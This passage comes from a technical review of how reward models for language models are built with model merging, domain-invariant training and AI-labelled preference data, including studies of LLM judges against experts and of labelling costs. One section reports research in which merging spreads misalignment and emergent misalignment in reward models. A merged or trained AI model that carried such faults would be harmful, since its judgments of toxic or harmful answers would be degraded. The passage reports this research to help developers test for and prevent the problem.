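Averaging is the simplest way to merge. Most of the alternatives work with task vectors, the differences between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of its base model. Writing τ for a task vector, task arithmetic adds the changes from both models to the base:

θ_merged = θ_base + λτ₁ + λτ₂

In the earlier example, suppose the base weight was 0.50. The reward model's change is then +0.30 and the domain model's is −0.30. Multiplying these changes by 0.65 and 0.35 and adding both to 0.50 gives 0.59 again, so averaging two models is a special case of task arithmetic. If both changes are instead multiplied by 1, they cancel, and the merged weight returns to the base value of 0.50.

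TIES and DARE are two ways of reducing this interference. TIES has three steps:

1. In each task vector, keep only the largest changes, for example the top 40%, and set the others to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the sizes of the positive and negative changes, and choose the direction with the larger total.
3. Average the changes that point in the chosen direction and ignore the rest.

If the two models' changes to a weight are +0.30 and −0.10, and the first step keeps both, adding them gives +0.20. TIES keeps only the positive change, which gives +0.30.

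DARE randomly drops some of the weight changes from fine-tuning and scales up the rest to compensate. If it drops 60% of the changes, a change of 0.30 has a 60% chance of becoming zero and a 40% chance of becoming 0.75. The average is still 0.30, but two models' changes now overlap in fewer places. A developer can then combine the results by task arithmetic or TIES.

### Text preferences for images

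After DogeRM, the same four researchers used these methods to move preferences in the other direction. *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) merges a text-only reward model with Llama 3.2 Vision, an 11-billion-parameter model that reads text and images, so that the result can judge answers about pictures. The merged model keeps the vision model's image-processing parts and the reward model's scalar head, and combines the two models' language layers, which is possible because both come from Llama 3.1 8B. The paper's formula for task arithmetic leaves out the base weights, presumably by mistake, since the weight changes alone don't make a working model.

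The table gives results for the Tulu-2.5 reward model. VL-RewardBench contains 1,250 pairs of answers about images. TextVQA has questions about text in pictures, and MMMU-Pro has difficult ones from many academic subjects. For each question in these two benchmarks, Llama 3.2 Vision wrote eight answers and the scorer chose one.

| Scorer | VL-RewardBench | TextVQA | MMMU-Pro, standard | MMMU-Pro, question inside the image |
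|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0 | 48.2 | 29.2 | 18.4 |
| Text reward model alone | 38.9 | 42.6 | 29.8 | 21.4 |
| Vision model as judge | 42.9 | 46.4 | 28.8 | 19.8 |
| Vision model describes image, text reward model scores | 43.8 | 43.2 | 30.9 | 23.4 |
| Merged, plain average | 51.0 | 54.7 | 27.8 | 22.1 |
| Merged, task arithmetic | 57.9 | 59.0 | 31.0 | 22.7 |
| Merged, TIES | 56.2 | 64.2 | 29.1 | 22.6 |
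| Merged, DARE and task arithmetic | 59.7 | 58.8 | 30.3 | 22.4 |
| Merged, DARE and TIES | 57.4 | 57.3 | 31.6 | 22.0 |

The best merge raised accuracy on VL-RewardBench by 20.8 points, but more than half of that gain only brought it up to chance. A reward model that can't process images tends to give the more detailed description a higher score, even if it is false. For a photo of a tray, the text reward model gave 1.21 to an answer that mentioned two hot dogs and some fries, and 0.57 to the correct answer, two portions of fries. After the best merge, the scores were 0.63 and 2.59. The merged model clearly used the image, since its accuracy fell from 59.7% to 44.5% when the image was removed.

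On MMMU-Pro, merging made almost no difference. When the question appeared inside the image, having the vision model describe the image for the text reward model worked better than any merge. On the standard version, most merged models scored slightly higher without the image than with it. Li and colleagues suggest that these questions depend more on reasoning than on vision. If so, the merge transferred the ability to notice that an answer contradicts an image, but not much ability to recognize sound reasoning about the image.

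Results with a second text reward model, Tulu-3, show the risk of choosing a merging method by one benchmark. TIES gave the highest VL-RewardBench score, 66.0%, close to GPT-4o's 65.8% at the time. The same merged model scored 28.3% on TextVQA, below the 48.2% expected from random guessing. Four of the five Tulu-3 merges scored below random on TextVQA.

The method also needs some new data. Li and colleagues chose the merge settings using 400 preference pairs about images, and 100 more to break ties. A vision-language model labelled the pairs, so no person had to judge them, but someone still had to create them. Accuracy on the pairs ranged only from 46.5% to 58.0% across all the settings tried, and with 400 pairs the standard error is about 2.5 points. Many of the choices between settings were therefore hardly better than random, which may explain why merges with similar accuracy on these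 pairs performed so differently on TextVQA.

### Applying the method to other domains

Neither study included medicine, law or finance, the fields where expert labels cost the most. Lin and colleagues used only 7-billion-parameter models, and Li and colleagues used one vision model with 8-billion-parameter reward models. Neither group trained a policy on a merged reward model, and both gave limited computing resources and the sensitivity of reinforcement learning to its settings as reasons. Best-of-8 and best-of-16 sampling test a reward model much less severely than reinforcement learning, in which the policy can drift towards answers that the reward model overrates.

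More recent studies of merged text generators offer some guidance, although they don't test scoring. In *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following*, Lyu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama 3.1 8B base model further on clinical notes and medical literature. The resulting model had medical knowledge but followed instructions poorly, so they merged it with Meta's general chat model. Their best method, spherical interpolation, follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, to avoid shrinking them.

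The merged model with the best medical average had 40% of the weight on the chat model. It averaged 70.4% on medical question sets, compared with 69.0% for the clinical model and 68.5% for the chat model. A different merge, with 70% of the weight on the chat model, was best at following instructions. It kept 98.3% of the chat model's score for following instructions and averaged 69.7% on the medical sets. Making nine merges took 40 minutes, whereas fine-tuning the clinical model on 409,593 instruction examples took over 18 hours.

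The merge preserved medical knowledge, which is encouraging, but the clinical model was only half a point ahead of the general chat model on medical questions before the merge. A developer should check that a medical model has more medical knowledge than the reward model before merging them. Lyu and colleagues used automatic scores, such as the overlap between a generated summary and a reference. No clinicians judged the output, so the study doesn't show whether a merged model can recognize what a doctor would prefer.

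Merging did reduce the need for labelled examples later on. A merged model fine-tuned on 64 examples of radiology report summarization matched the clinical model fine-tuned on 256. By analogy, a merged model might be a good starting point for training a reward model on a small set of expert preferences, although nobody in these studies tried that.

Merging raises a different problem for models trained by reinforcement learning, as many newer domain models are. DogeRM's experts instead learned from example answers. Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, examined three agents trained by reinforcement learning from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The coding agent differed from the base model in only 3.2% of its weights, the tool-using agent in 46.2% and the long-document agent in 54.3%. Many of these changes occurred in only one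 agent. Averaging the three models cuts such a change to a third of its size, even though the other two have no competing change.

Yuan and colleagues' method averages the changes that several models share and keeps the others at full strength. An improved version enlarges the unshared changes by up to 20% to compensate for the effect of averaging on the shared ones. Across 12 tests, the improved version scored 66.6 on average, compared with 63.3 for DARE with task arithmetic, 58.3 for task arithmetic alone and 57.8 for the best single agent. A DogeRM merge with λ at 0.35 shrinks changes found only in the domain model to 35% of their size and those found only in the reward model to 65%. The merge therefore loses part of what the reward model learned about preferences in places where the domain model has no changes to contribute. Yuan and colleagues' method could probably avoid this, but none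 of the reward model tests described here included it.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, found that the outcome also depends on which skills are merged. They trained experts in mathematics, science, code, instruction following and tool use by reinforcement learning, with programs checking the answers, then added 60% of each expert's task vector to the base model. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the merged model scored 54.9% on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 52.3% for the mathematics expert. On IFBench, which tests how well models follow precise instructions, the base model scored 30.3%, the instruction-following expert 49.0% and the merged model 41.0%, so merging lost about 40% of the expert's gain.

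The task vectors help explain the difference. Those for mathematics and science pointed in slightly similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.022 in a middle layer (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). The similarity was at most about 0.002 for any pair involving instruction following or tool use. The reasoning experts reinforced one another, but they did not reinforce instruction following, which weakened.

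This pattern fits DogeRM's results well. Merging in mathematics models made reward models better at judging code, but the Llama merges scored lower on Chat-Hard, which partly tests whether a judge can tell which answer follows the instructions. If the pattern holds for reward models generally, merging should extend more easily to science than to fields where quality depends on tone, caution or exact compliance with a request. Law and medicine need both kinds of judgment, so a developer should test whether a merged medical reward model can judge how answers address a patient as well as whether they are correct.

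Cohere, a company that builds language models for businesses, merged expert models and then did further preference training, partly to repair flaws that merging had introduced. It used a reward model trained on human preference data to rank answers. *Command A* (2025), its technical report, states that merging experts doesn't guarantee that the final model matches human preferences. Cohere merged text generators, but the same caution seems reasonable for a merged reward model.

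### Faults that come with the weights

A merge adds everything the other model learned, including its faults. According to Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), Hammoud and colleagues (2024) showed that merging one misaligned model with well-behaved models can make the result unsafe. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a merged model may behave in unsafe ways that none of its source models did, and lists safe merging for medicine as an unsolved problem.

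Merging can also weaken safety when the other model has no specific fault but never had safety training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) mixed a base model's weights back into its instruction-tuned version. Scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell towards the base model's level of roughly 43% to 60%, although hazardous knowledge stayed about the same. This drop matters to a developer who needs a reward model to recognize toxic answers, even if, as the researchers argue, it creates no new risk to the public because anyone can already download the base model. MetaMath and MAmmoTH were mathematics fine-tunes of the Llama 2 base model, so merging with either may weaken safety judgments in the same way.

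The experiment by Choudhary and colleagues in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* comes closest to reward-model scoring. They fine-tuned one copy of a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-point scale, and another to refuse harmful prompts. The grading model was correct on 77.0% of prompts. When they merged the two models with equal weights, grading accuracy was at most 12.9% across four merging methods. Refusal dropped much less, from 88.0% for the refusing model alone to between 81% and 85%.

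The likely cause is a difference in the size of the weight changes. The refusing model had trained on about 29 times as many examples, and its changes were four to five times larger in every layer. A λ of 0.35 can therefore understate the domain model's influence. If the domain model's changes are 4.5 times as large as the reward model's, it contributes about 70% of the combined change (0.35 × 4.5 = 1.58, against 0.65). Comparing the sizes of the two task vectors before merging takes little compute and might prevent this problem.

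Dataset size didn't fully explain the collapse, since grading accuracy still reached only 20.0% at best when Choudhary and colleagues gave both copies the same number of examples. Output format may also have contributed. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, and the untrained Gemma model scored 0.3%, so low scores probably reflect models that refused or wrote something other than a grade. A reward model can't fail this way because it always returns a number, but that would also make damaged judgment harder to notice.

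Faults in reward models can spread beyond the domain where they began. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on bad examples from one narrow field makes a model worse in unrelated fields. A Llama reward model trained on 1,000 medical pairs preferred the harmful answer in 97% of legal pairs and 95% of sports pairs. Language models trained on the same examples shifted much less, giving the harmful answer a higher probability in 42% of legal pairs after fine-tuning and 70% after DPO.

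These faults came from training on preference pairs, not from merging. None of these experiments merged a faulty domain model into a reward model, so the size of the risk is unknown. But the results are a good reason to test a merged medical reward model on law, safety and ordinary chat, because a fault from the medical model might also affect scores outside medicine. The reward model also inherits values from its base model, and merging doesn't remove them.

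### Reusing old labels in a new domain

Merging adds another model's knowledge to old preference data. A domain-invariant reward model instead applies the old data directly to a new domain, using only unlabelled text from that domain. Wu and Choudhury (2025) developed DIAL, a method for training such a model, and tested it on Gemma 2B in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*.

The model has two heads. The reward head learns from labelled pairs in the old domain. The other head, the critic, learns to distinguish the internal representations of old-domain text from those of new-domain text. The rest of the network trains against the critic until its representations of the two domains are similar. If good answers from both domains end up in the same region, the reward head can score new-domain answers without labels from that domain.

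Wu and Choudhury proved a bound on how well this can work:

error in new domain ≤ error in old domain + K × W / 2

W is the Wasserstein distance between the domains, roughly how far one set of texts has to move to match the other. K limits how quickly the reward can change as the text changes. The bound assumes that the same true reward applies in both domains. If patients value different things in a medical answer than Reddit users do, making the two domains look alike won't reveal the difference. DIAL can also match the wrong groups. Wu and Choudhury give the example of a model that learns to pick a vegetable out of a group of fruits and then has to pick a fruit out of a group of vegetables. It could align vegetables with vegetables and keep rejecting fruit.

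They compared DIAL with a reward model trained only on the old labels and with one trained on labels from the new domain.

| Transfer | Measure | Old labels only | DIAL | New-domain labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Reddit answers to Korean, Thai and Chinese | Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Formal rewrites to original Reddit text | Accuracy | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 10 labelled safety examples to the full dataset | Accuracy | 0.84 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
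| Short fragments of arguments to full student essays | Correlation with human scores | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.86 |

DIAL worked best on the Korean, Thai and Chinese texts, which were machine translations of the same kinds of Reddit discussions as the old domain, so the preferences were almost guaranteed to carry over. Moving from fragments to whole essays changed what makes an answer good, and there DIAL closed less than a fifth of the gap to a model trained on new labels. An expert domain would probably resemble the essays more than the translations.

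Merging requires a domain model from the same base and some labelled examples for choosing λ, but no training. DIAL requires unlabelled answers from the new domain and a full training run with a critic, which Wu and Choudhury warn can be unstable. Merging seems more useful when the reward model lacks knowledge, as in mathematics, and DIAL when it has the knowledge but fails to detect familiar qualities in an unfamiliar form. If a low-resource language has no good fine-tuned model to merge, DIAL may be the only usable method of the two. Wu and Choudhury didn't compare DIAL with merging, so there is no direct test of which works better in the same domain.

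## Experiments that replace human labels with model judgments

Merging and domain-invariant training both reuse existing preference labels. A developer who needs labels for new answers can get them from a language model instead of people, and train the reward model on them in the same way. Some methods also skip comparing the answers, and instead generate each pair so that one answer should be worse.

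### How an LLM judge labels a pair

An LLM judge is a language model that a developer prompts to compare answers. The prompt contains the user's request, two answers marked A and B, and a question, such as which answer is more honest. The developer reads the probability that the judge assigns to each letter as the next token. If "A" gets 0.28 and "B" gets 0.12, the label is 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.12), or 70% for A.

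The reward model can train directly on the judge's percentage. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the predicted preference equals the label, which for a 70% label means a score gap of about 0.85. With a plain label of "A is better", the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training pushes the scores apart even if the judge was unsure.

Judges also tend to favour an answer because of its position. Lee and colleagues, in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), asked Google's PaLM 2 models to compare the same answers in both orders. The largest version picked the same position both times in 18% of pairs and the smallest in 56%. Randomising the order stops this bias from favouring one source of answers, but individual labels can still be wrong. Asking in both orders and averaging the results works better but takes twice as many judgments. If the judge gives an answer a 70% probability of being better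 when it appears first and 40% when it appears second, its label becomes 55%, and the target gap shrinks to 0.20. ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a judge that computes the probabilities for both orders.

A judge that reasons before its verdict may reach different verdicts on different attempts, so a developer can also sample several and average them. Lee and colleagues found that this didn't bring the labels closer to human ones. Averaging reduces random variation from the reasoning, but it doesn't correct a consistent bias, such as overrating long summaries.

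Another option is to give the judge more information. *Anyprefer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o web search results and a reward model's scores to help it rank five answers to each prompt, then used the best and worst answers as a preference pair. GPT-4o also checked the pairs and sent weak ones back to be redone, with revised prompts for both the model writing the answers and the judge. The extra information helps with facts the judge can look up, but the same model still ranks the answers and decides which pairs are good enough.

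### From Constitutional AI to UltraFeedback

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced most of this procedure in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They first had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers to harmful requests, and fine-tuned it on the rewritten answers. The resulting model then wrote two answers to each of 182,831 prompts, and a judge compared them under a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. When the judge reasoned before choosing, the probabilities it gave the two answers were close to 0% or 100%, so the researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%.

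These AI labels covered only harmlessness, while the helpfulness labels came from 135,296 human comparisons. Crowdworkers judged the final policy less harmful than earlier policies trained on human labels for both qualities, and about as helpful. The experiment therefore supports replacing human labels for a quality that people can describe in a few written principles.

Lee and colleagues replaced all the human labels for a task with AI labels and compared the resulting policy with one trained on human labels. On summaries of Reddit posts, human raters preferred the AI-label policy to the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the human-label policy. When raters compared the two policies directly, they preferred each equally often. In a separate test, raters judged 88% of the AI-label policy's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the human-label policy. The AI labels matched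 human labels on about 78% of the summary pairs.

UltraFeedback (Cui and colleagues, 2023) applied AI labelling to general chat. It collected four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts from a pool of 17 models, and GPT-4 scored every answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Scoring each answer once is cheaper than comparing every pair, and the scores also record how much better one answer is than another.

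After *Constitutional AI*, other researchers replaced the comparison with two opposite prompts, one asking for a good answer and one for a bad one. UltraFeedback became a standard training set, and the Allen Institute for AI used a similar design for its Tülu 3 models in 2024, with 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o as the judge. Lee and colleagues' result encouraged developers to treat AI labels as roughly equal to human ones, but later tests on the same kind of summaries were less favourable to AI labels.

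### Reward models trained on each kind of label

In *RMBoost*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on human labels, several kinds of synthetic preference data, and mixtures of the two. The largest version of PaLM 2 generated the synthetic data. The table shows the percentage of human choices between summaries of Reddit posts that each reward model predicted correctly.

| Base of the reward model | Human labels | AI labels | Opposite prompts | Deliberate edits | Human and AI labels | Human labels and edits |
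|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Nano-1 | 74.6 | 68.8 | 70.7 | 71.5 | 73.8 | 77.3 |
| Gemini-Nano-2 | 80.5 | 71.5 | 73.8 | 73.4 | 79.7 | 82.8 |
| PaLM 2-XXS | 71.5 | 63.3 | 67.7 | 66.8 | 70.3 | 72.7 |
| Gemma 2B | 70.7 | 62.5 | 64.5 | 65.7 | 67.7 | 71.5 |

Replacing the human labels with AI labels lowered the reward models' accuracy by 6 to 9 points, and adding AI labels to the human ones didn't improve any of the four models. The AI labels were clearly a worse guide to which summaries people prefer. This is consistent with the tie that Lee and colleagues found, since a reward model that is several points less accurate can still train a policy that people like as much.

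Part of the loss probably comes from the texts rather than the labels. The human-labelled training pairs came from the same collection as the test pairs, whereas the judge's pairs contained newly written summaries. The judge was also a 2023 model. When GPT-4 produced the edited pairs instead, the Gemini-Nano-1 reward model reached 73.0% without any human labels, less than 2 points below its result with them. The larger Gemini-Nano-2 reached 73.8%, almost 7 points below its own result with human labels.

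The small differences between the synthetic methods are weak evidence that one is better than another. Nearly all the accuracies for the Gemini and PaLM models are exact multiples of 1/256, which suggests that Shen and colleagues scored only 256 test pairs. If so, deliberate edits beat opposite prompts on Gemini-Nano-1 by only two pairs.

Shen and colleagues explain the weakness of AI labels by comparing how often each label would occur in AI and human data. Suppose 99% of people prefer answer A, and an AI judge reverses the true verdict 20% of the time. The label "B is better" then appears in about 20.6% of the judge's labels for such pairs but only 1% of the human ones, so training in effect gives that wrong label about 20 times its proper weight. Methods that fix in advance which answer will be worse avoid most of these mistakes, but they introduce a different kind of bias because the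 answers no longer look like a model's ordinary output.

### Deliberate edits

In Shen and colleagues' RMBoost method, a model writes one answer, and the developer decides whether the second should be better or worse. The model then rewrites the first answer accordingly, using a list of qualities to change. For example, it might reduce a summary's coverage and accuracy. Replacing the list with general instructions to write a good or bad answer lowered accuracy on long-form questions from 68.0% to 63.7% in the mixed-data experiments.

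ByteDance Seed, which trains the vision-language model Seed1.5-VL, decided not to use preference pairs made by inserting errors into good answers. Its report cites several studies in which reward models trained on such pairs learned to recognise the edit and generalised poorly. If every rejected answer is a good answer with one sentence altered, the reward model could identify it by a slight break in style. It could then reach a low loss without learning to check facts, and may fail on ordinary answers whose errors match the surrounding style.

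ByteDance Seed's team samples several answers to questions with known solutions, and existing models check each answer against the solution. Correct answers in the required format rank highest, followed by wrong answers in that format, then wrong answers that ignore it. All of the answers are ordinary model output, so wrong answers can't be identified by signs of editing. The method only works for questions with known solutions, which rules out much of medicine and law.

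The report did not measure this itself, and Shen and colleagues' results suggest that the problem is avoidable. Their reward models trained only on edited pairs predicted 66% to 73% of the human choices on test pairs with no deliberate edits. One reason may be that RMBoost makes some answers better and others worse, so traces of editing don't reveal the label. But when the edited pairs were mixed with real data, a variant that only made good answers worse beat RMBoost on two of three datasets, including 79.3% against 77.3% on summaries. The real pairs may have kept the reward model from relying on the edits.

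### A stronger model's answer against a weaker one's

A simpler method avoids both judges and edits by pairing an answer from a larger model with one from a smaller model and labeling the larger model's answer as better. According to Shen and colleagues, Kim and colleagues used this rule for synthetic preference data in 2023. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that neither answer has to be good, because a policy learns from the difference between the answers (the delta) and can therefore produce better answers than either.

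Geng and colleagues showed how strong this effect can be in a small experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, which wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After they trained it by DPO to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two, the average rose to 81.1, and nearly every word was a heading. When they reversed the labels, the average fell to 1.1. Fine-tuning on the three-heading answers alone lowered it to 4.4, because the model copied those answers.

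The main experiment applied DPO to a version of Tülu 3 that had not yet had preference training, using different sets of preference pairs. The original Tülu 3 data contain answers from models of up to 72 billion parameters and GPT-4o's judgments. The replacement data contain only answers from small models. The last column is the average score across 11 tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction-following.

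| Preference pairs | Average score of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Same Qwen 3B and 1.5B answers, labelled by GPT-4o | 57.5 | 62.9 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | several models | 63.0 |

The two Qwen 3B rows are the most useful for evaluating AI labels because they use the same answers and differ only in the labels. The size rule agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5% of pairs, and the choice of labels made little difference to the average score. A developer with two models of clearly different quality may therefore not need a judge. The recipe also worked on another starting model, OLMo 2 7B, scoring 55.0 compared with 54.8 for the original preference data.

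On the MATH test, however, the chosen answers came from a stronger model. Qwen 3B scored 63.1 and the starting model 31.2, so the rise to 42.6 after training could partly reflect the quality of those answers. The Llama pairs give cleaner evidence on grade-school mathematics, where the Llama model scored 75.7, just below the starting model's 76.0, and training on its answers raised the starting model's score to 81.5.

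Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the quality gap between the paired models' answers grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Two pairings made the policy worse than the starting model. Both used a 72-billion-parameter model's answers as the preferred ones and a 14- or 32-billion-parameter model's answers as the rejected ones. DPO lowered the probability of both answers in these pairs, and Geng and colleagues suspect this taught the policy to avoid answers better than its own.

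The paper also proves a version of the claim for logistic regression, where each model is a direction in a high-dimensional space and its accuracy depends on the cosine between that direction and the correct one. Suppose the student has a cosine of 0.6 (70% accuracy) and the two teachers have cosines of 0.4 (63%) and 0.2 (56%). Copying either teacher would make the student worse, but moving towards the first and away from the second gives a net push of 0.2 in the correct direction. The push in other directions is mostly harmless at first, because in many dimensions the teachers' errors are nearly at right angles to the student's. The proof requires that the teachers' errors don't reinforce one the student already has. For example, if larger models are wordier and the student already writes too much, the pairs could make the student even wordier.

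The Allen Institute used the approach in *Olmo 3* (2025), with a much wider gap in model size. For its reasoning models, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones. Further fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone hurt the model, but preference training on the pairs improved it. For the ordinary chat models, the developers combined pairs labeled by model size with pairs scored by a judge model. A newer judge and newer answer-writing models didn't help at first, and the developers had to make sure the rejected answers were poor enough.

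All of this evidence comes from policies trained by DPO, not from reward models with a scalar head. The difference matters because a reward model has to compare answers from a single policy, which are usually close in quality. If it trains on a 3B model's answers against a 1.5B model's, it may learn to recognise the larger model's style. The heading experiment shows that training readily picks up an irrelevant difference if it consistently matches the labels. A direct test would be to train a reward model on size-rule pairs and score it on RM-Bench, where favouring the stronger writer rarely helps.

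### Synthetic pairs without text

Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, skip the writing of answers altogether. Their method, LENS, starts from a small set of labelled pairs and makes new ones out of the numbers that a language model uses internally to represent an answer:

1. Llama 3.1 8B reads each answer, and LENS saves the last layer's representation.
2. A small network, a variational autoencoder, learns to compress each representation to 16 numbers and rebuild it. It also learns to keep chosen and rejected answers apart.
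3. LENS adds a little random noise to the 16 numbers and rebuilds a full representation, which now stands for an answer that nobody has written.
4. The new representations keep the labels of the originals, and a small scoring network trains on old and new pairs together.

The labels are safe to reuse only if the noise is small. Tao and colleagues prove that the true score gap of a new pair is at least the original gap minus two terms, one that grows with the noise and one for reconstruction error. A pair therefore keeps its order if its original gap is larger than the two terms combined, but it may flip if the gap is smaller.

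The researchers began with 1,000 human-labelled pairs and expanded the data up to eightfold. They tested each reward model by using it to pick the best of 16 answers, then scored the chosen answer with a stronger reward model from the Skywork series.

| Source of the added pairs | Chat, original data | Chat, eightfold | Summaries, original data | Summaries, eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answers, labelled by a trained reward model | 1.49 | 1.93 | 0.69 | 1.23 |
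| New answers, model judges its own | 1.49 | 1.77 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| New answers, the likelier one labelled better | 1.49 | 1.32 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Noise added directly to representations | 1.43 | 1.46 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| LENS | 1.43 | 2.20 | 0.78 | 1.48 |

LENS did best on both datasets, and making the pairs took 0.2 hours instead of 3.6. The method in the third row, which labels answers by the probability the model assigns them, much as the endogenous reward does, made the reward model worse. This is evidence against using raw probabilities to label ordinary chat answers.

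No people judged these results. The Skywork model may share preferences with the data it scores, although GPT-4 also favoured, by 61% to 39%, a policy fine-tuned on answers picked by the LENS reward model. LENS also can't supply preferences missing from the original labels. With 100 human pairs, it raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93, far below the 1.43 from 1,000 human pairs alone. In an expert field, LENS can therefore get more out of a small set of specialist labels, but it can't replace them.

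### Agreement with specialists

Developers would most like to replace expert labels, but LLM judges agree with experts less often than the results on summaries might suggest. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* (Szymanski et al., 2025) found that the overall preferences of LLM judges matched those of experts on 68% of pairs in dietetics and 64% in mental health, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

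Model judges do better when specialists have already decided what to look for. For OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), physicians wrote detailed criteria for answers to 5,000 health conversations, such as whether an answer tells the user to seek emergency care. When judging whether an answer met a criterion, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. A developer would still have to pay physicians to write the criteria, but could then have the model apply them to any number of answers.

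Zhou and colleagues extended Anyprefer to medical images and reported an average improvement of 30% on three datasets. The measures included the overlap between a generated report and a reference text. A model can improve on these measures even if its judge disagrees with radiologists, so the result is weak evidence of whether the preference labels were medically sound.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests judgment in AI safety research, a field with no answer key. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps only the 92 comparisons in which the labeller was strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

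The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Almost all the other models were within two standard deviations of chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the strongest models on general tasks. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the benchmark can't rank the models. It does show that models that are strong on other tasks still aren't reliable judges here. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it. That is a problem for reward models, which always compare answers to the same prompt.

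A commenter on the forum LessWrong objects that the labellers in *TASTE* had about ten minutes per proposal and the models had no web search, so neither could form a considered opinion. More time might raise both figures, but nobody has measured which would rise more. A larger test would also help, and Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built one from 1,099 real research proposals, with expert judgments on 327 proposals, to see whether models can spot unsound methods before anyone spends money on them.

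### Noise in the human labels

Human labels are noisy too. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time. In Baig and colleagues' study, two expert researchers agreed on only 53% of comparisons before discussion. Discussion and a filter for strong confidence raised this to 68%, and keeping only pairs with a wide score gap raised it to 77%. On the 50 final pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

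A simple model helps separate noise from poor judgment. Suppose each pair has a correct answer, and each labeller independently picks it with the same probability p. Two labellers then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If they agree 77% of the time, each is right about 87% of the time, and a judge that matches their labels 60% of the time would be right on about 64% of pairs. Noise would therefore explain only a small part of the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers. But if the researchers agree only 53% of the time, each would be right just 62% of the time, and a developer who bought one expert label per pair, with no discussion, would get little more than Fable 5 provides.

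Whether labelling errors are random or consistent matters as well as how many there are. If equally accurate labellers make independent errors and agree 73% of the time, each is right about 84% of the time, and the majority of five is right about 97% of the time. Taking the majority of five votes from one model judge improves accuracy much less, because the judge repeats most of its errors. Similarly, a reward model trained on enough human labels can average out random mistakes, but it will learn a judge's consistent mistakes as if they were preferences.

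Consistent labels can also make a reward model look better than it is. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, reward models predicted held-out UltraFeedback labels with 80% to 93% accuracy, but human choices between summaries with only 71% to 80%. The paper describes both datasets as human-rated, although GPT-4 supplied the UltraFeedback scores. The UltraFeedback pairs were easier because the researchers kept only the best and worst answers, and only when their scores differed by at least 1.5 points. A single judge is also more predictable than a group of people, and a reward model that has learned the patterns in its labels will score well on a test labelled by the same judge.

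## Experiments on cost, fixed budgets and mixed labels

One human label costs as much as a hundred or more AI labels, so comparing equal numbers of each ignores the main advantage of AI labels. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared the two at equal cost. They trained three open base models (Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) to hold helpful conversations and to summarize Reddit posts, and spent between $100 and $13,000 on the preference pairs for each training run.

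### What a preference pair costs

Banerjee and colleagues generated synthetic preference data with two open models. Using a random persona, an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 wrote a conversation or a Reddit post, then two candidate answers or summaries. Qwen3 32B compared the candidates 32 times in random order, generating reasoning each time, and the majority vote became the label. At one commercial provider's prices, a finished pair cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarization.

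Banerjee and colleagues assumed that a human pair costs $1.30. They estimated this from a 2022 red-teaming project, in which crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful answers. The project cost at least $60,000 and produced 39,000 to 45,000 conversations. At that price, a human pair costs about 130 times as much as a synthetic one for helpfulness and 67 times as much for summarization.

Almost all of the cost of the synthetic data came from judging. The helpfulness data cost $1,068.23, of which $15.56 went to writing the texts and $1,052.67 to judging them. About $775 of the judging cost was for text the judge wrote, including its reasons. On average, 91.9% of the 32 votes on a pair matched the majority, so a single vote would have given the same label for roughly 92% of pairs, at less than a twentieth of the cost.

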